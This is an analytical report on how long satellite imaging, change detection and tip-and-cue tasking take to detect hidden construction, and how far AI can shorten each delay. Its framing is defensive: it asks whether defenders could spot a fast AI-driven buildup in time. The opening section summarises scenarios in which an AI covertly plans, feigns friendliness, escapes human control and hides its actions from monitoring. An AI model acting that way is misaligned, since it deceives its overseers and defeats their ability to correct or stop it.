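# AI in intelligence analysis and the time it takes to detect a physical buildup

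## What has to be timed, and why a faster builder matters

Governments use satellites, intercepted communications, informants and public records to look for large construction projects that a rival has not announced, such as a missile field, a uranium enrichment plant or a row of new factories. Noticing the construction and working out what it is for both take time. Software now does some of this work. The US Department of Defense has applied machine learning to surveillance imagery since 2017, when it began Project Maven.

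The debate about advanced AI has raised a new question about detecting physical buildups. If one actor can think much faster than its opponents but still has to pour concrete, install machines and wait for deliveries, can the opponents detect the construction in time, and does their own AI help them? To answer this, we need to list the delays between the start of construction and the finished intelligence report, put a figure on each, and work out roughly which ones software can shorten.

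The defenders are the governments and intelligence services that watch for a dangerous buildup and could act on a warning. A fast builder is an actor that plans and designs far faster or better than the defenders do. It could be, for example, a superhuman AI system or a group that has one.

### Where the question comes from

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better than people at designing machines, so each generation could produce a more capable successor. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces this idea from Good through the science fiction author Vernor Vinge to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the strategic consequence a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely.

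*Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes his takeover scenario in four stages. Researchers first build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement. In the third stage, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping human control. It acts openly only in the fourth stage. Defenders who want a warning therefore have to notice something in the third stage, which could be the construction of new factories or weapons if the plan calls for them.

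The usual reply is that construction is slow and hard to hide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites comparatively slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that AI will, at least in the short term, let anyone manufacture weapons fast enough to gain a decisive advantage. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that war demands large investments in personnel and equipment, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became a thousand times more productive.

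In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, described his team's study of how an AI might cause human extinction. One way was to manufacture a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, which would require industrial-scale chemical production and some way to evade international monitoring. The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to operate without people, and the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough. Extinction is much harder to achieve than domination, so the team's doubts do not all carry over to domination. The need to stay hidden for long enough does carry over, and nobody can check whether an AI could meet it without numbers for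 detection time.

*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an essay on the superintelligence-risk website If Anyone Builds It, offers a good counterargument. It accepts that an AI needs physical infrastructure but argues that the AI could use ours. The AI could take control of existing industrial machines, order from existing DNA synthesis laboratories, and use existing robots to build better robot factories. On this view, there might be little new construction to see until late. But the new robot factories are still construction, so the dispute is partly about whether they go up before or after the AI has what it needs to prevail.

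The amount of building also depends on the weapon. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* assesses each route to dominance by what materials it needs and how long the actor would have to control the AI. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, biological weapons need a wet laboratory, and cyberweapons need only a computer. Satellites can help a good deal against nuclear projects but hardly at all against cyberweapons. The time it takes to detect construction therefore matters for only some routes to a decisive advantage.

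Where a warning does bear on the outcome, it can help a great deal. The same essay distinguishes capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use, such as a nuclear arsenal, from those that lose their value once others know of them, such as an AI laboratory's secret drone swarm. Detecting the swarm is therefore a large part of defending against it. But a warning can also start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) sees reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival to stop it from pulling ahead, but argues that they might risk nuclear war rather than accept its decisive advantage, especially if they could see that its AI was improving explosively. Defenders therefore need a report that is accurate as well as early.

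### From breaking ground to a report

Intelligence services call the cycle that turns a question into a report tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination (TCPED). UCGIS's *Geospatial Intelligence and National Security*, an entry in a reference work for geographers, gives this as the historical description of the craft in the United States. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023), a doctrine note, defines each part. Tasking is taking in a request and assigning sensors and staff to it. Collection is gathering raw data, and processing is putting the data into a usable format. Exploitation is working out what the data mean, which may show that more are needed. Dissemination is giving others access to the result.

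TCPED starts with a request, and nobody requests an image of a site they don't know about. Any measure of how long a project stays secret must therefore start earlier, when the first machines arrive. There are eight delays between that arrival and the report.

| Step | The delay ends when | Place in TCPED |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Becoming visible | the works have changed the ground enough to show in an image | none; it depends on the builder |
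| 2. Imaging | a satellite records a usable image of the place | tasking and collection |
| 3. Delivery | the image is on the ground, in a form that people and software can open | processing |
| 4. Flagging | software or a person marks the place as changed or unusual | exploitation |
| 5. First look | an analyst examines the flagged place and decides to pursue it | exploitation |
| 6. Joining sources | analysts have linked the image to other evidence | exploitation, often with new tasking and collection |
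| 7. Judging purpose | analysts reach a view of what the site is for | exploitation |
| 8. Reporting | the report goes out to people who can act on it | dissemination |

How long the defenders wait for an image depends on the revisit time, the interval between two chances for a satellite or constellation to image the same place. Ordinary cameras do not work in darkness or through cloud, so the defenders also use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a form of radar imaging that does. When they do not know where to look, they carry out a broad area search, looking for a kind of site or activity across a large region.

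Flagging relies on change detection, which compares images of one place over time to find differences that matter. Any detector also flags things of no interest, and its false alarm rate is how often it does so per image, per area or per day. False alarms slow the next step because an analyst has to look at each one before dismissing it, while the flag for the real site waits in the same queue.

A flag may lead to a second image through tipping and cueing, in which one sensor's detection directs another, usually sharper, sensor to the same place. The work then returns to collection for a while. The search for other evidence is all-source analysis, which combines imagery with intercepted signals, human reports and public material. In activity-based intelligence, analysts reverse the usual order by collecting data on everything that happens in an area and linking it afterwards by place and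 time, hoping to find activity that nobody was looking for. According to the doctrine note, this is the preferred approach for the future in British defence strategy.

### The two sums

Detection time is the time from the start of physical work at a site to a report that says what the builder is building there. If t₁ to t₈ stand for the eight delays, then:

detection time = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ + t₆ + t₇ + t₈

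Build time runs from the start of physical work to the moment when the builder can use the new capability. Warning time is what remains of it after the report:

warning time = build time − detection time

A negative result means the report came too late, and even a positive one may not leave governments enough time to decide and act.

The first formula is exact only if every step waits for the one before, and in practice some steps overlap. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the parts of TCPED as running "sequentially, concurrently or independently". Software can scan one image while a satellite takes the next, and an analyst can start working out a site's purpose before the last source has come in. When two tasks run side by side, only the longer one adds to the total. Suppose an analyst asks on the same morning for a sharper image, which takes six days, and for a search of intercepted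 messages, which takes ten. Together they add ten days, and getting the image in three days would save no time. The sum of the delays is therefore an upper limit, and an agency can take less time than that by reorganising its work so that more steps overlap, with or without AI.

If a detector overlooks the site in one image, detection is delayed at least until the next usable image. With a usable image every ten days and a 50% chance of a flag on each, misses add ten days on average. An analyst who wrongly dismisses the site can cause a much longer delay, because the case may stay closed until something else reopens it.

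### An invented site

The following example, whose figures are all invented, lets us add up the delays. On day 0, a builder breaks ground on a 20-hectare site in a country of 1,000,000 km², where 20,000 other construction sites are open. The buildings have roofs by day 150, and the plant starts operating on day 300. The defenders do not know that the site exists.

The invented site covers twenty hectares, or 0.2 km². That is roughly a square 450 metres on a side and one five-millionth of the country, but it is large by the standards of automated search. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, 2023) describes SMART, a US intelligence research programme that set out to find heavy construction in satellite images automatically. The programme's dataset covers sites of more than 8,000 m², including all the land that the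 work takes up, and the invented site is 25 times that size. The programme also divides construction into phases that correspond to the example's calendar. The earliest phase its annotators label is site preparation, when machines clear and shape the ground. Active construction follows, from the foundations up, and then post construction, once the work appears complete.

The other 20,000 sites are the harder problem. They average one per 50 km², but construction clusters. In one region of about 400 km² near Dubai, Goldberg and colleagues counted more than 250 construction activities between 2014 and 2021. If each had lasted two years, about sixty would have been open at any one time, or one for every 6 or 7 km². A builder could choose a district like that so that other construction surrounds the site. The defenders have to pick out one site in 20,001 from a series of images that the same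 researchers call sparse and irregular, especially at high resolution.

Until day 150, a satellite can record foundations, floor plans and perhaps some heavy equipment being brought in. After that, the roofs hide the fitting-out as it continues. A report on day 60 would give the defenders 240 days of warning, compared with ten for a report on day 290. The later report would also have to rely more on activity around the buildings and on other sources.

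### What a faster builder changes

The second formula works in days, so defenders must cut a day from their detection time for every day the builder saves if they are to keep the same warning. If a faster builder cut the example's build time from 300 days to 200, they would have to detect the buildup 100 days sooner. If their detection time had been 80 days, even detecting it immediately would not be enough.

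AI used by defenders also has a limit. In another invented example, detection takes 100 days. Waiting for the site to become visible and for satellites to pass over it takes 40 of those days, and people spend the other 60 reading, comparing and writing. Software that did the people's work a hundred times faster would cut the total to just under 41 days, and making it a thousand times faster would save only about another half a day. More capable AI could shorten the remaining wait only by pointing the satellites better or getting more out of a poor image.

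The defenders may well have such software. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* predicts that AI built on current methods will take months to years to become strongly superintelligent, so several projects will advance together and none will have a massive lead. *Against racing to AGI* argues that competitors may always be able to catch up if well-resourced thieves can steal a leading model. Neither argument rules out a builder getting far ahead, but both make it reasonable to ask what the defenders could do with AI nearly as good as the builder's.

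A fast builder would save much of its time before day 0, when its planners design the plant, choose the land and order the parts. Satellites don't record that work, and neither formula includes it. If a design that used to take two years takes a week, the builder may still need 300 days on the ground, and then the warning time stays the same. But the defenders would lose nearly two years in which an engineer might have talked or a supplier might have reported a strange order, and either could have told them where to look before construction began.

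## Getting an image of the site in time

An image of a construction site can arrive late because no satellite has passed over the site in usable conditions, or because a satellite has taken the picture but not yet sent it down. In the list of eight delays, these are the waits for imaging and for delivery. Since the 1960s, engineers have cut the wait for delivery from days or weeks to hours or minutes. The wait for imaging still depends on orbits, weather, the size of the country and what else the satellite's owners want to photograph.

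### Delivery: from film capsules to radio

The United States flew CORONA, its first successful series of photographic spy satellites, from 1960 to 1972. Each satellite recorded its pictures on film and dropped the film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught as it came down by parachute. Staff developed the film and sent it to photo-interpreters in Washington. The Space Review's *Intersections in real time*, a history of the system that later replaced film, puts the delay at days or even weeks.

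During an eight-day mission, a picture waited in orbit for up to eight days, depending on when the camera took it. Colonel William King ran Samos, an Air Force programme that tried to send pictures down by radio. He allowed another three days after recovery for all the photographs to become available. On those figures, an interpreter would have received pictures between three and eleven days old, or about seven on average.

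The usual example of what this delay could cost is the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Warsaw Pact troops entered the country in the early hours of 21 August 1968 to end a programme of liberal reforms. According to the NRO's *CORONA J Performance Evaluation Report, Mission 1104-1 and 1104-2* (1969), a technical record from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, a CORONA satellite had gone up on 7 August. Aircraft caught its first capsule on 14 August and its second on 22 August, a day after the invasion. (The dates are what tie this particular mission to the accounts of the crisis.)

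The late film was very clear. The CIA (2009), drawing on a history by Jeffrey Richelson, describes airfields packed with aircraft and Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czech ones. The capsule that came down in time was less help because, according to The Space Review, its photographs were taken too early to show clear signs of the buildup. In a footnote, the same history passes on a story from Dino Brugioni, a former photo-interpretation official. He said that a later, closer look at the first capsule's film revealed the painted stripes, which the interpreters had missed. Nobody has been able to confirm this, but if he was right, the defenders already had their evidence a week before the invasion.

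Getting the film back faster would probably not have changed much either. The CIA argues that it did not really need satellites by then, because other sources had shown by the end of July that the Warsaw Pact was mobilised for an invasion. On 3 August its analysts reported that the Soviet high command appeared to have prepared enough to intervene if the politicians wanted it. The agency is judging its own record, but the timing supports its argument. The Soviet leaders did not make the decision until 18 August, so no earlier photograph could have shown it.

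Sending satellite pictures by radio was an old idea, but it was hard to send enough of them. A Samos satellite developed its film on board, scanned it and transmitted the result while a ground station was in view. The second version needed five to eight minutes for each frame. King calculated that a satellite that returned its film to Earth could photograph 100 targets a day for three days, and that a radio system would have to work reliably for 40 days to cover as many. Officials cancelled the radio version of Samos and kept the film-return version.

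A later proposal, Film-Readout GAMBIT, would have sent some images down within 20 minutes of taking them, but others might have taken five days. A designer who quotes only the fastest time can make a system sound far more useful in a crisis than it would be. The same caution applies to the delivery times companies advertise today.

The KH-11, also called KENNEN, was the first spy satellite to take photographs with an electronic sensor instead of film. The NRO launched it on 19 December 1976. It sent images to the ground through a relay satellite, so it did not have to wait until it was over a ground station. On 21 January 1977 the acting head of the CIA showed President Carter pictures that were only a day or two old. The CIA official Albert Wheelon had ordered work on such a system in 1963. The Space Review attributes part of the thirteen-year delay to immature technology, but also to a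 lack of demand, because intelligence officials could not agree whether they needed crisis imagery within an hour or within a few days.

Commercial imaging satellites now send their pictures by radio too. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so an operator with a ground station near a pole can usually collect images once per orbit. Computers then correct the images for the angle of view and place them on a map. For the invented site, a reasonable estimate is that this adds six hours, or a quarter of a day.

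AI can shorten delivery time a little further. In a speech summarised by the NRO (2026), its director, Chris Scolese, described software that processes images on board the satellite and recognises things in real time. Such a satellite could send down a short alert before the full image. The hours saved could matter a great deal for detecting a troop movement, but for a plant that takes 300 days to build, eliminating delivery time altogether would save a quarter of a day.

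### How often a satellite comes back

The wait for an image depends first on revisit time. In 2023 figures from Goldberg and colleagues, revisit times vary widely among the satellites that supplied imagery to SMART, the American research programme on detecting construction.

| Satellites | Finest detail | Usual time between images of one place |
|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 15 m in black and white, 30 m in colour | 15 days |
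| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5 to 10 days |
| Planet | 3 to 5 m | 1 day |
| WorldView | 0.3 to 0.5 m | 1 to 6 months |

Landsat, Sentinel-2 and Planet's satellites photograph almost all land as they pass over it, whether or not anyone has requested an image. A second Landsat, launched in 2021, has since roughly halved the interval in the first row. WorldView's satellites instead turn to photograph places that customers have ordered, and they can return to a chosen place within days. The interval of one to six months applies to ordinary places, which include any site that the defenders do not know about.

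Newer constellations return much more often. *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the imaging company BlackSky, claims hourly monitoring of a location, up to 15 times a day between dawn and dusk. This is the company's own best-case figure for its product, and it may predate the paper, whose references end in 2023. The NRO has added more than 200 satellites over the last several years but has not published a revisit time for them. The number of satellites is not enough to calculate one, because they vary in size and purpose and the agency does not say how many of them take pictures.

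A satellite company that can photograph one point every hour needs far longer to photograph a whole country. Suppose that one sharp image covers 25 km² (5 km by 5 km). The invented country, at 1,000,000 km², needs 40,000 such images. If a constellation can take 2,000 images a day, one sweep of the country takes 20 days, even in perfect weather and with no other customers served. The same constellation could easily photograph a single harbour 15 times in a day, because 15 images are less than 1% of its daily output.

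In early 1968, the committee that set requirements for American reconnaissance satellites imagined a pair that would warn of attack by photographing between 70,000 and 140,000 designated targets a year, or about 190 to 380 a day. If the defenders already had a list of the invented country's 20,001 construction sites and used the pair for nothing else, photographing every site once would take between 52 and 104 days.

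Satellites that take sharper images cover less ground, mostly because sharper images contain more data. At ten metres per pixel, a square kilometre takes 10,000 pixels. At half a metre it takes four million, so the sharper camera has to record and send 400 times as much data for the same ground. A sharp camera also has a narrow field of view, and the satellite must turn to point it.

The detail defenders lose by using coarser images matters more at some stages of the work than at others. The invented site covers 20 hectares, which is about 2,000 pixels at ten metres per pixel and 800,000 at half a metre. Either resolution is enough to show that somebody has cleared a large field. A lorry ten metres long and two and a half metres wide takes up a quarter of one pixel in the coarse image and about 100 pixels in the sharp one, so coarse images are poor for working out what the lorries are bringing.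 Agencies can use a coarse image of the whole country to decide where to point a sharper satellite.

Resolution also affects when the site becomes visible. Suppose the builder clears one hectare a day and software needs about 100 changed pixels to detect a change. At ten metres per pixel, 100 pixels cover one hectare, which the builder has cleared by the end of day 1. At the 30 metres of Landsat's colour pixels, they cover nine hectares, which takes until the end of day 9. The coarser resolution therefore delays the earliest possible detection by eight days, not counting the wait for the satellite's next pass.

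### What "persistent surveillance" amounts to

Military planners and satellite companies call repeated observation of a place "persistent surveillance," but the observation is not continuous. A satellite in low orbit has any one place in view for only a few minutes per pass and spends just part of that time imaging it. Fifteen pictures between dawn and dusk still leave gaps, and an ordinary camera records nothing useful at night.

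A satellite can stay above one spot on the equator only at a height of about 36,000 km. That is some sixty times as high as a typical imaging satellite, so it would need a mirror about sixty times as wide to capture equally fine detail (for example, sixty metres instead of one). A drone or a balloon can keep a site in view for hours or days, but it needs access to the airspace or a vantage point across the border, and somebody has to know where to send it.

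Frequent images are usually enough to monitor a construction site, because foundations stay in place and an image taken on Thursday shows nearly everything that one taken on Wednesday would have shown. Hourly images help with tracking movement, such as deliveries and shift changes, but a builder who knows the satellites' schedule can time some of these to fall between passes.

### How radar makes an image

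Synthetic aperture radar works at night and through cloud because it supplies its own illumination, at wavelengths that pass through cloud. The satellite looks to one side of its track and sends out thousands of microwave pulses a second. The ground scatters a little of each pulse back, and the time the echo takes gives the distance to whatever reflected it. The finest difference in distance that the radar can measure is

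range resolution = c / 2B

where c is the speed of light and B is the band of frequencies in the pulse. With a band of 300 MHz, the radar can separate two objects half a metre apart along its line of sight.

Separating objects in the other direction, along the satellite's track, is harder. A radar beam spreads as it travels, and its width at the ground is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the length of the antenna. For a wavelength of 3 cm, a distance of 600 km and a three-metre antenna, this comes to six kilometres. Objects inside that width and at the same distance would appear as one.

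The remedy is to use the satellite's movement. While it flies those six kilometres, it keeps receiving echoes from the same object, and their frequency shifts as the satellite approaches the object and then moves away. A computer stores the echoes and combines them as though a single antenna six kilometres long, the "synthetic aperture", had received them. Detail along the track sharpens to about half the length of the real antenna, or 1.5 metres here, and does not get worse with distance. A satellite can capture even finer detail by keeping its beam on one spot for longer.

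A radar image looks like a black-and-white photograph, but it records how strongly each patch of ground reflects microwaves back to the satellite. Steel frames, vehicles, fences and the corners between walls and ground look bright. Calm water and smooth tarmac look dark because they reflect the pulses away from the satellite. Freshly dug earth is rougher than a field of crops and holds water differently, so radar can detect a new site at about the time machines start clearing it. Software can also compare two radar images to find changes.

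Radar has limits too. It records no colour, and a grainy pattern called speckle hides small details. Tall structures lean towards the satellite in the image, and steep hills cast shadows that return no echo. The short wavelengths that give the sharpest images do not penetrate far into dense forest. No imaging radar in orbit can see through an ordinary factory roof, so on day 150 the roofs at the invented site hide the machines from radar as well as from cameras.

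Radar satellites also cover less area at higher resolution. In its usual mode over land, Europe's Sentinel-1 radar covers a strip 250 km wide with detail of about 5 by 20 metres, and two satellites together repeat the same view every six days. Four such strips would span a square country of 1,000,000 km². A radar that concentrates on one spot for sub-metre detail covers only a few kilometres at a time, so imaging the whole country would again take 40,000 images. Transmitting also takes a lot of power, and a small radar satellite can do it for only some minutes of each orbit. Radar satellites can therefore have a whole country in view many times a day without taking new images of most of it.

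### Working out the wait

For a camera in orbit, the wait depends on the revisit interval R and on the chance p that a given pass finds the site clear of cloud. Over a long period of T days the satellite makes T/R passes, of which a share p are clear. Dividing T by the number of clear passes gives

mean gap between usable images = R / p

A satellite that passes over a site every five days and has a clear view half the time gets a usable image every ten days on average.

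The delay for a new site is slightly different, because construction does not begin just after a clear pass. On average the site becomes visible halfway between two passes, so the next pass is R/2 away. Each cloudy pass then adds another R, and if the passes are independent, the average number of cloudy ones before the first clear one is 1/p − 1. Added together:

mean wait for the first usable image = R × (1/p − 1/2)

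The invented country has a dry season, when half of all passes are clear, and a rainy season, when one in ten is. The defenders have cameras with ten-metre pixels that pass over every five days. They may also have radar that passes over every six days and always gets an image.

| Season | Mean gap, cameras only | Mean wait, cameras only | Mean wait, cameras and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (p = 0.5) | 10 days | 7.5 days | 2.4 days |
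| Rainy (p = 0.1) | 50 days | 47.5 days | 2.9 days |

The last column shows the wait for the first image from either kind of satellite, assuming their schedules are independent. Radar alone would take three days on average in either season. Adding radar shortens the wait slightly when the sky is clear and by more than six weeks in the rainy season.

Some waits are much longer than the average. If the rainy season lasted long enough, the cameras would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting no clear view in the first 140 days. By then the builder would be ten days from finishing the roofs, and the cameras would have missed the foundations and floor plans. Real cloud also comes in spells, so a cloudy pass makes the next one more likely to be cloudy. The mean gap between clear views is still R/p, but it is now the average of many short gaps and a few very long ones. If construction starts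 at the beginning of a long cloudy spell, the first clear image comes much later than the formula for independent passes predicts.

Adding the other two delays gives the day the first usable image reaches the defenders. The site becomes visible in ten-metre images at the end of day 1, and delivery takes a quarter of a day. In the dry season, the image arrives on about day 9 with cameras alone, or about day 4 with radar as well. In the rainy season, it arrives on about day 49 with cameras alone, but still on about day 4 with radar as well.

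This only puts a picture of the site into an archive. If the software needs three usable images of the construction before it flags the site, waiting for the other two adds 20 days in the dry season and 100 in the rainy season for cameras, or 12 days for radar. An analyst who later needs a sharp optical photograph to tell a chemical plant from a warehouse will have to wait for a clear sky again, even if radar found the cleared ground quickly.

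More frequent passes bring diminishing returns. Going from an image every five days to one every day, at the same resolution, would cut the dry-season wait with cameras alone from 7.5 days to 1.5. Hourly images could save at most another day and a half, and probably less, because an overcast sky often stays overcast for more than an hour. In the rainy season, the change from five-day to daily images would save 38 days, though radar does better.

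### When nobody takes the picture or passes it on

A satellite that photographs only on request may also be assigned to another target when it passes the site. If q is the chance that the operator gives a pass to this site, independent of the weather, the mean gap between images becomes R/(pq). A sharp camera that could photograph the site every day, with a clear view half the time and one pass in four available, would provide an image every eight days on average. During a war elsewhere, q might fall to one in twenty, and the gap would grow to 40 days. If nobody has listed the site as a target, q is close to zero, and the defenders depend on a general sweep or an image of a neighbouring target to capture it.

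AI has the best chance of shortening the wait for imaging by improving how satellites are scheduled. Scolese said that the NRO's fleet would grow beyond what human operators can manage, and that AI could simplify requests and plan work across the whole constellation. Good scheduling software can swap a cloudy target for a clear one minutes before a pass, or fit in a low-priority site on the way to an important one. This raises both p and q in the formula. The NRO has given no figure for the improvement. It is limited because p and q cannot exceed one, so even with perfect scheduling and clear skies, the defenders would still have to wait for a satellite to pass over the site.

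Governments that buy their imagery also depend on the seller and on the seller's government. American licences allow Washington to restrict what its companies collect and sell. Washington can also buy exclusive rights to images, as it did in late 2001 for the Ikonos satellite's images of Afghanistan. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been supplying through a US purchasing programme. A customer who loses access may wait indefinitely for an image, even if satellites pass over the site every hour in clear weather.

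A state with its own satellites need not worry much about losing a commercial supplier of images. Landsat and Sentinel data do not depend on a commercial seller either, since both programmes publish their images free of charge. Defenders who had lost their commercial supplier could still use these images to see the invented site as a 2,000-pixel patch of bare ground, but they would lack the half-metre images that show the foundations and the lorries.

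## Deciding where to look closely

Coarse images of the invented country show thousands of patches of bare ground. The defenders cannot take sharp images of them all, so they use tipping and cueing to choose which ones to photograph.

### How a cue leads to a sharp image

A cue is an alert that a place may deserve a closer look. It usually comes from a sensor that covers a lot of ground in little detail. Low-resolution cameras and radar can raise a cue soon after the builder starts clearing land. Satellites that locate radio transmitters can raise one if the crews or their vehicles transmit. Infrared sensors work well for fires and volcanoes because they detect heat, but the invented plant may give off little unusual heat until it starts operating on day 300.

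Software then ranks the cue against all the others, and a scheduler assigns the highest-ranked ones to satellites with high-resolution cameras. If the new image shows a ploughed field, the defenders dismiss the cue and can adjust the software to rank similar ones lower. If it shows foundations, they move the site up the list and order more images.

Weissman, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*, worked out the whole procedure for ships. (They call the alert a "tip" and the imaging task a "cue".) Their software predicts each ship's position from its tracking broadcasts and raises an alert if the ship turns up more than 3 km away. With the settings they used, the alert's score is

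score = ½ × (1 − 3/d) + ½ × 1/(1 + ln(1 + h))

where d is the distance in kilometres between the ship and its predicted position, and h is the number of hours for which the forecast stays reliable. The first half measures how odd the behaviour is and the second how urgent the photograph is. A ship that is 6 km out, with a forecast good for three hours, scores 0.46. If a construction site were just as odd but would look much the same for 30 days, it would score 0.32. The rule sensibly puts the ship first, because the ship is about to leave. But if odd ships turn up every day, the site may never reach the top.

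Weissman and colleagues tested the scheduler on 104 tasks (four alerts about ships and 100 invented places), using three simulated satellites over one evening of five and a half hours. It scheduled 81 to 83 of them, depending on the settings. The simulation accepted images of complete cloud cover, so a real evening would have produced fewer useful pictures.

### Ordering images by hand and by software

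When people task satellites, an analyst writes a request, other staff rank it against everyone else's, and a planner fits it into a satellite's schedule. Operators at the NRO used to command each satellite individually, according to Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* (2025). The NRO's director wants users to be able to ask in plain English how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait and have software do the rest.

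The NRO's best-known work on this is a research programme called Sentient. A declassified fact sheet, the NRO's *Sentient Program* (2019), describes "an automated tipping and cueing system" that alerts its users, requests images based on what the satellites can feasibly collect, and has a display that helps analysts understand the automated decisions. The programme's aims include learning normal patterns and detecting departures from them, according to the NRO's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019). Heavily redacted talking points from September 2016 (NRO, 2019) add that the software should identify missing information and coordinate the satellites to collect it.

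None of these documents gives a success rate or the time from cue to image, so they are evidence of what the NRO wanted, not of how well the approach worked. Looking for departures from normal patterns may also miss a new plant in a district full of building work, even though the same plant would stand out in an empty valley.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has published actual times, though for volcanoes. *Fully Automated Volcano Monitoring and Tasking with Planet SkySat Constellation* (Mason, Holzmann and colleagues, 2023) describes software that runs without operations staff. It collects alerts every hour from satellites, volcano observatories and weather agencies, and about once a week it orders a half-metre-resolution image of the highest-priority volcano from the company Planet.

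In the researchers' examples, the software ordered the image on the day of the alert. A satellite photographed Sabancaya, in Peru, one day later. Acceptable images of Sheveluch, in Russia, and Fagradalsfjall, in Iceland, took nine and eleven days, with eight attempts each. Three attempts at Yasur, in Vanuatu, had produced no acceptable image when the researchers presented their results. Of the system's first 82 orders, 54 expired without a picture that met Planet's standards, usually because of cloud.

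Automation had therefore removed nearly all the delay that people cause, but the wait could still be more than a week. If a staffed office had taken two days to place each order, the nine- and eleven-day waits would have been about eleven and thirteen days.

Ordering the sharp image automatically may save the defenders more time than that. Normally an analyst looks at the coarse image, decides the place is interesting and only then asks for a sharp one. If software orders the sharp image as soon as the cue arrives, a satellite can take it while the cue is still in the analysts' queue.

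Companies sell similar services. Planet's satellites photograph nearly all land every day, and in 2023 it also had 21 sharper ones that it could point at chosen places. Its *Low-latency satellite imagery informs critical decisions* advertises tip and cue to customers. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) reports that the imaging company Maxar has a contract to detect aircraft, ships, vehicles and railcars for the US agency that analyses imagery. Maxar must deliver within hours of taking the picture, but that deadline doesn't include the wait for the satellite. The service also covers chosen sites, so it would help little with a site that nobody has noticed.

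### Choosing targets in orbit

A satellite can also run the whole procedure by itself during a single pass. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes a July 2025 test on the satellite CogniSAT-6, which tilted its camera forward and photographed the ground about 500 km ahead. Software on board found the clouds and chose a clear area, and the satellite turned back to photograph that area as it passed overhead. This took less than 90 seconds, with no human involved.

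Most satellites could not do this without changes. Before the flight, Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues explained in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (2025) that moving an image from the camera to the processor can normally take minutes, but the test allowed only seconds, so they considered transferring only some of the pixels or colours. The satellite must also turn quickly, and *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) notes that highly agile sensors are rare.

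If the satellite that raises the cue has no sharp camera, it has to pass the cue to another satellite. Without a link between them, the cue waits until the first satellite reaches a ground station, and the order for a closer image then waits until the second one does. If each satellite has one ground contact per 90-minute orbit, the two waits average 90 minutes in total. In *Multi-Asset New Observing Systems Flight Demonstration*, Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) plan to avoid these waits with low-speed communication links that are always available. Their software would also place a new order automatically when an observation fails.

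The project, which NASA calls FAME, is meant to connect dozens of satellites from different operators without a central controller. Loft Orbital (2026), one of those operators, announced that its flight demonstrations would begin in June 2026. According to Irish Tech News' *NASA JPL, Ubotica and Open Cosmos collaboration*, other satellites are expected to take follow-up images within minutes, but this will be possible only when a suitable satellite is already close to the target.

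At a construction site, saving an hour and a half hardly matters for bare ground, which will still be visible tomorrow. It could matter on the day a lorry delivers a large machine that the crew moves indoors the same afternoon. For the rest of the work, the defenders would gain more from avoiding clouds, which JPL says block optical sensors up to two-thirds of the time. Imaging a site under cloud would still have to wait.

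### How many cues to accept

Software can raise alerts much faster than satellites can check them. An earlier version of JPL's volcano system raised fewer than 200,000 alerts between 2004 and 2017 and obtained 9,050 images from a NASA satellite, about one for every 22 alerts. The new version raised 657,142 alerts in 16 months. By June 2023 it had ordered 92 of the half-metre images, or roughly one for every 7,000 alerts, although it also collected many coarser ones. The NRO has far more satellites, but in April 2026 its deputy director described its capabilities as "considerable – yet still finite".

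Suppose that in the dry season the coarse satellites produce 200 cues a day in the invented country. Forty of them point to real construction, and the rest to ploughed fields, floods and other changes. The defenders can attempt 120 sharp images a day, but only half are clear, so they can settle 60 cues. Their ranking software puts 30 of the 40 real sites among its top 50 cues and 36 among its top 100.

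The cue from the invented site comes on day 30, when the defenders have been running the system for 60 days. They take accepted cues in order of arrival.

| Cues accepted per day | Chance of accepting the site's cue | Cues already waiting | Average wait | Day of the sharp image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | almost none | 2 days | 32 |
| 100 | 90% | 2,400 | about 40 days | about 70 |
| 200 | 100% | 8,400 | about 140 days | about 170 |

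If the defenders accept 100 cues a day and resolve 60, the queue grows by 40 a day and reaches 2,400 after 60 days. Clearing it takes another 40 days. If they accept everything, they are certain to photograph the site, but not until 20 days after the builder finishes the roofs. The strictest rule for accepting cues gives by far the best result unless the software rejects the site.

A rejected site may be cued again, because in the dry season the coarse cameras get another usable image every ten days on average. If each cue has an independent 75% chance of being accepted, rejections add only about three days on average. But if the software rejects the site because the plant looks like a housing estate, it will probably reject it every time, and the three-day estimate won't apply.

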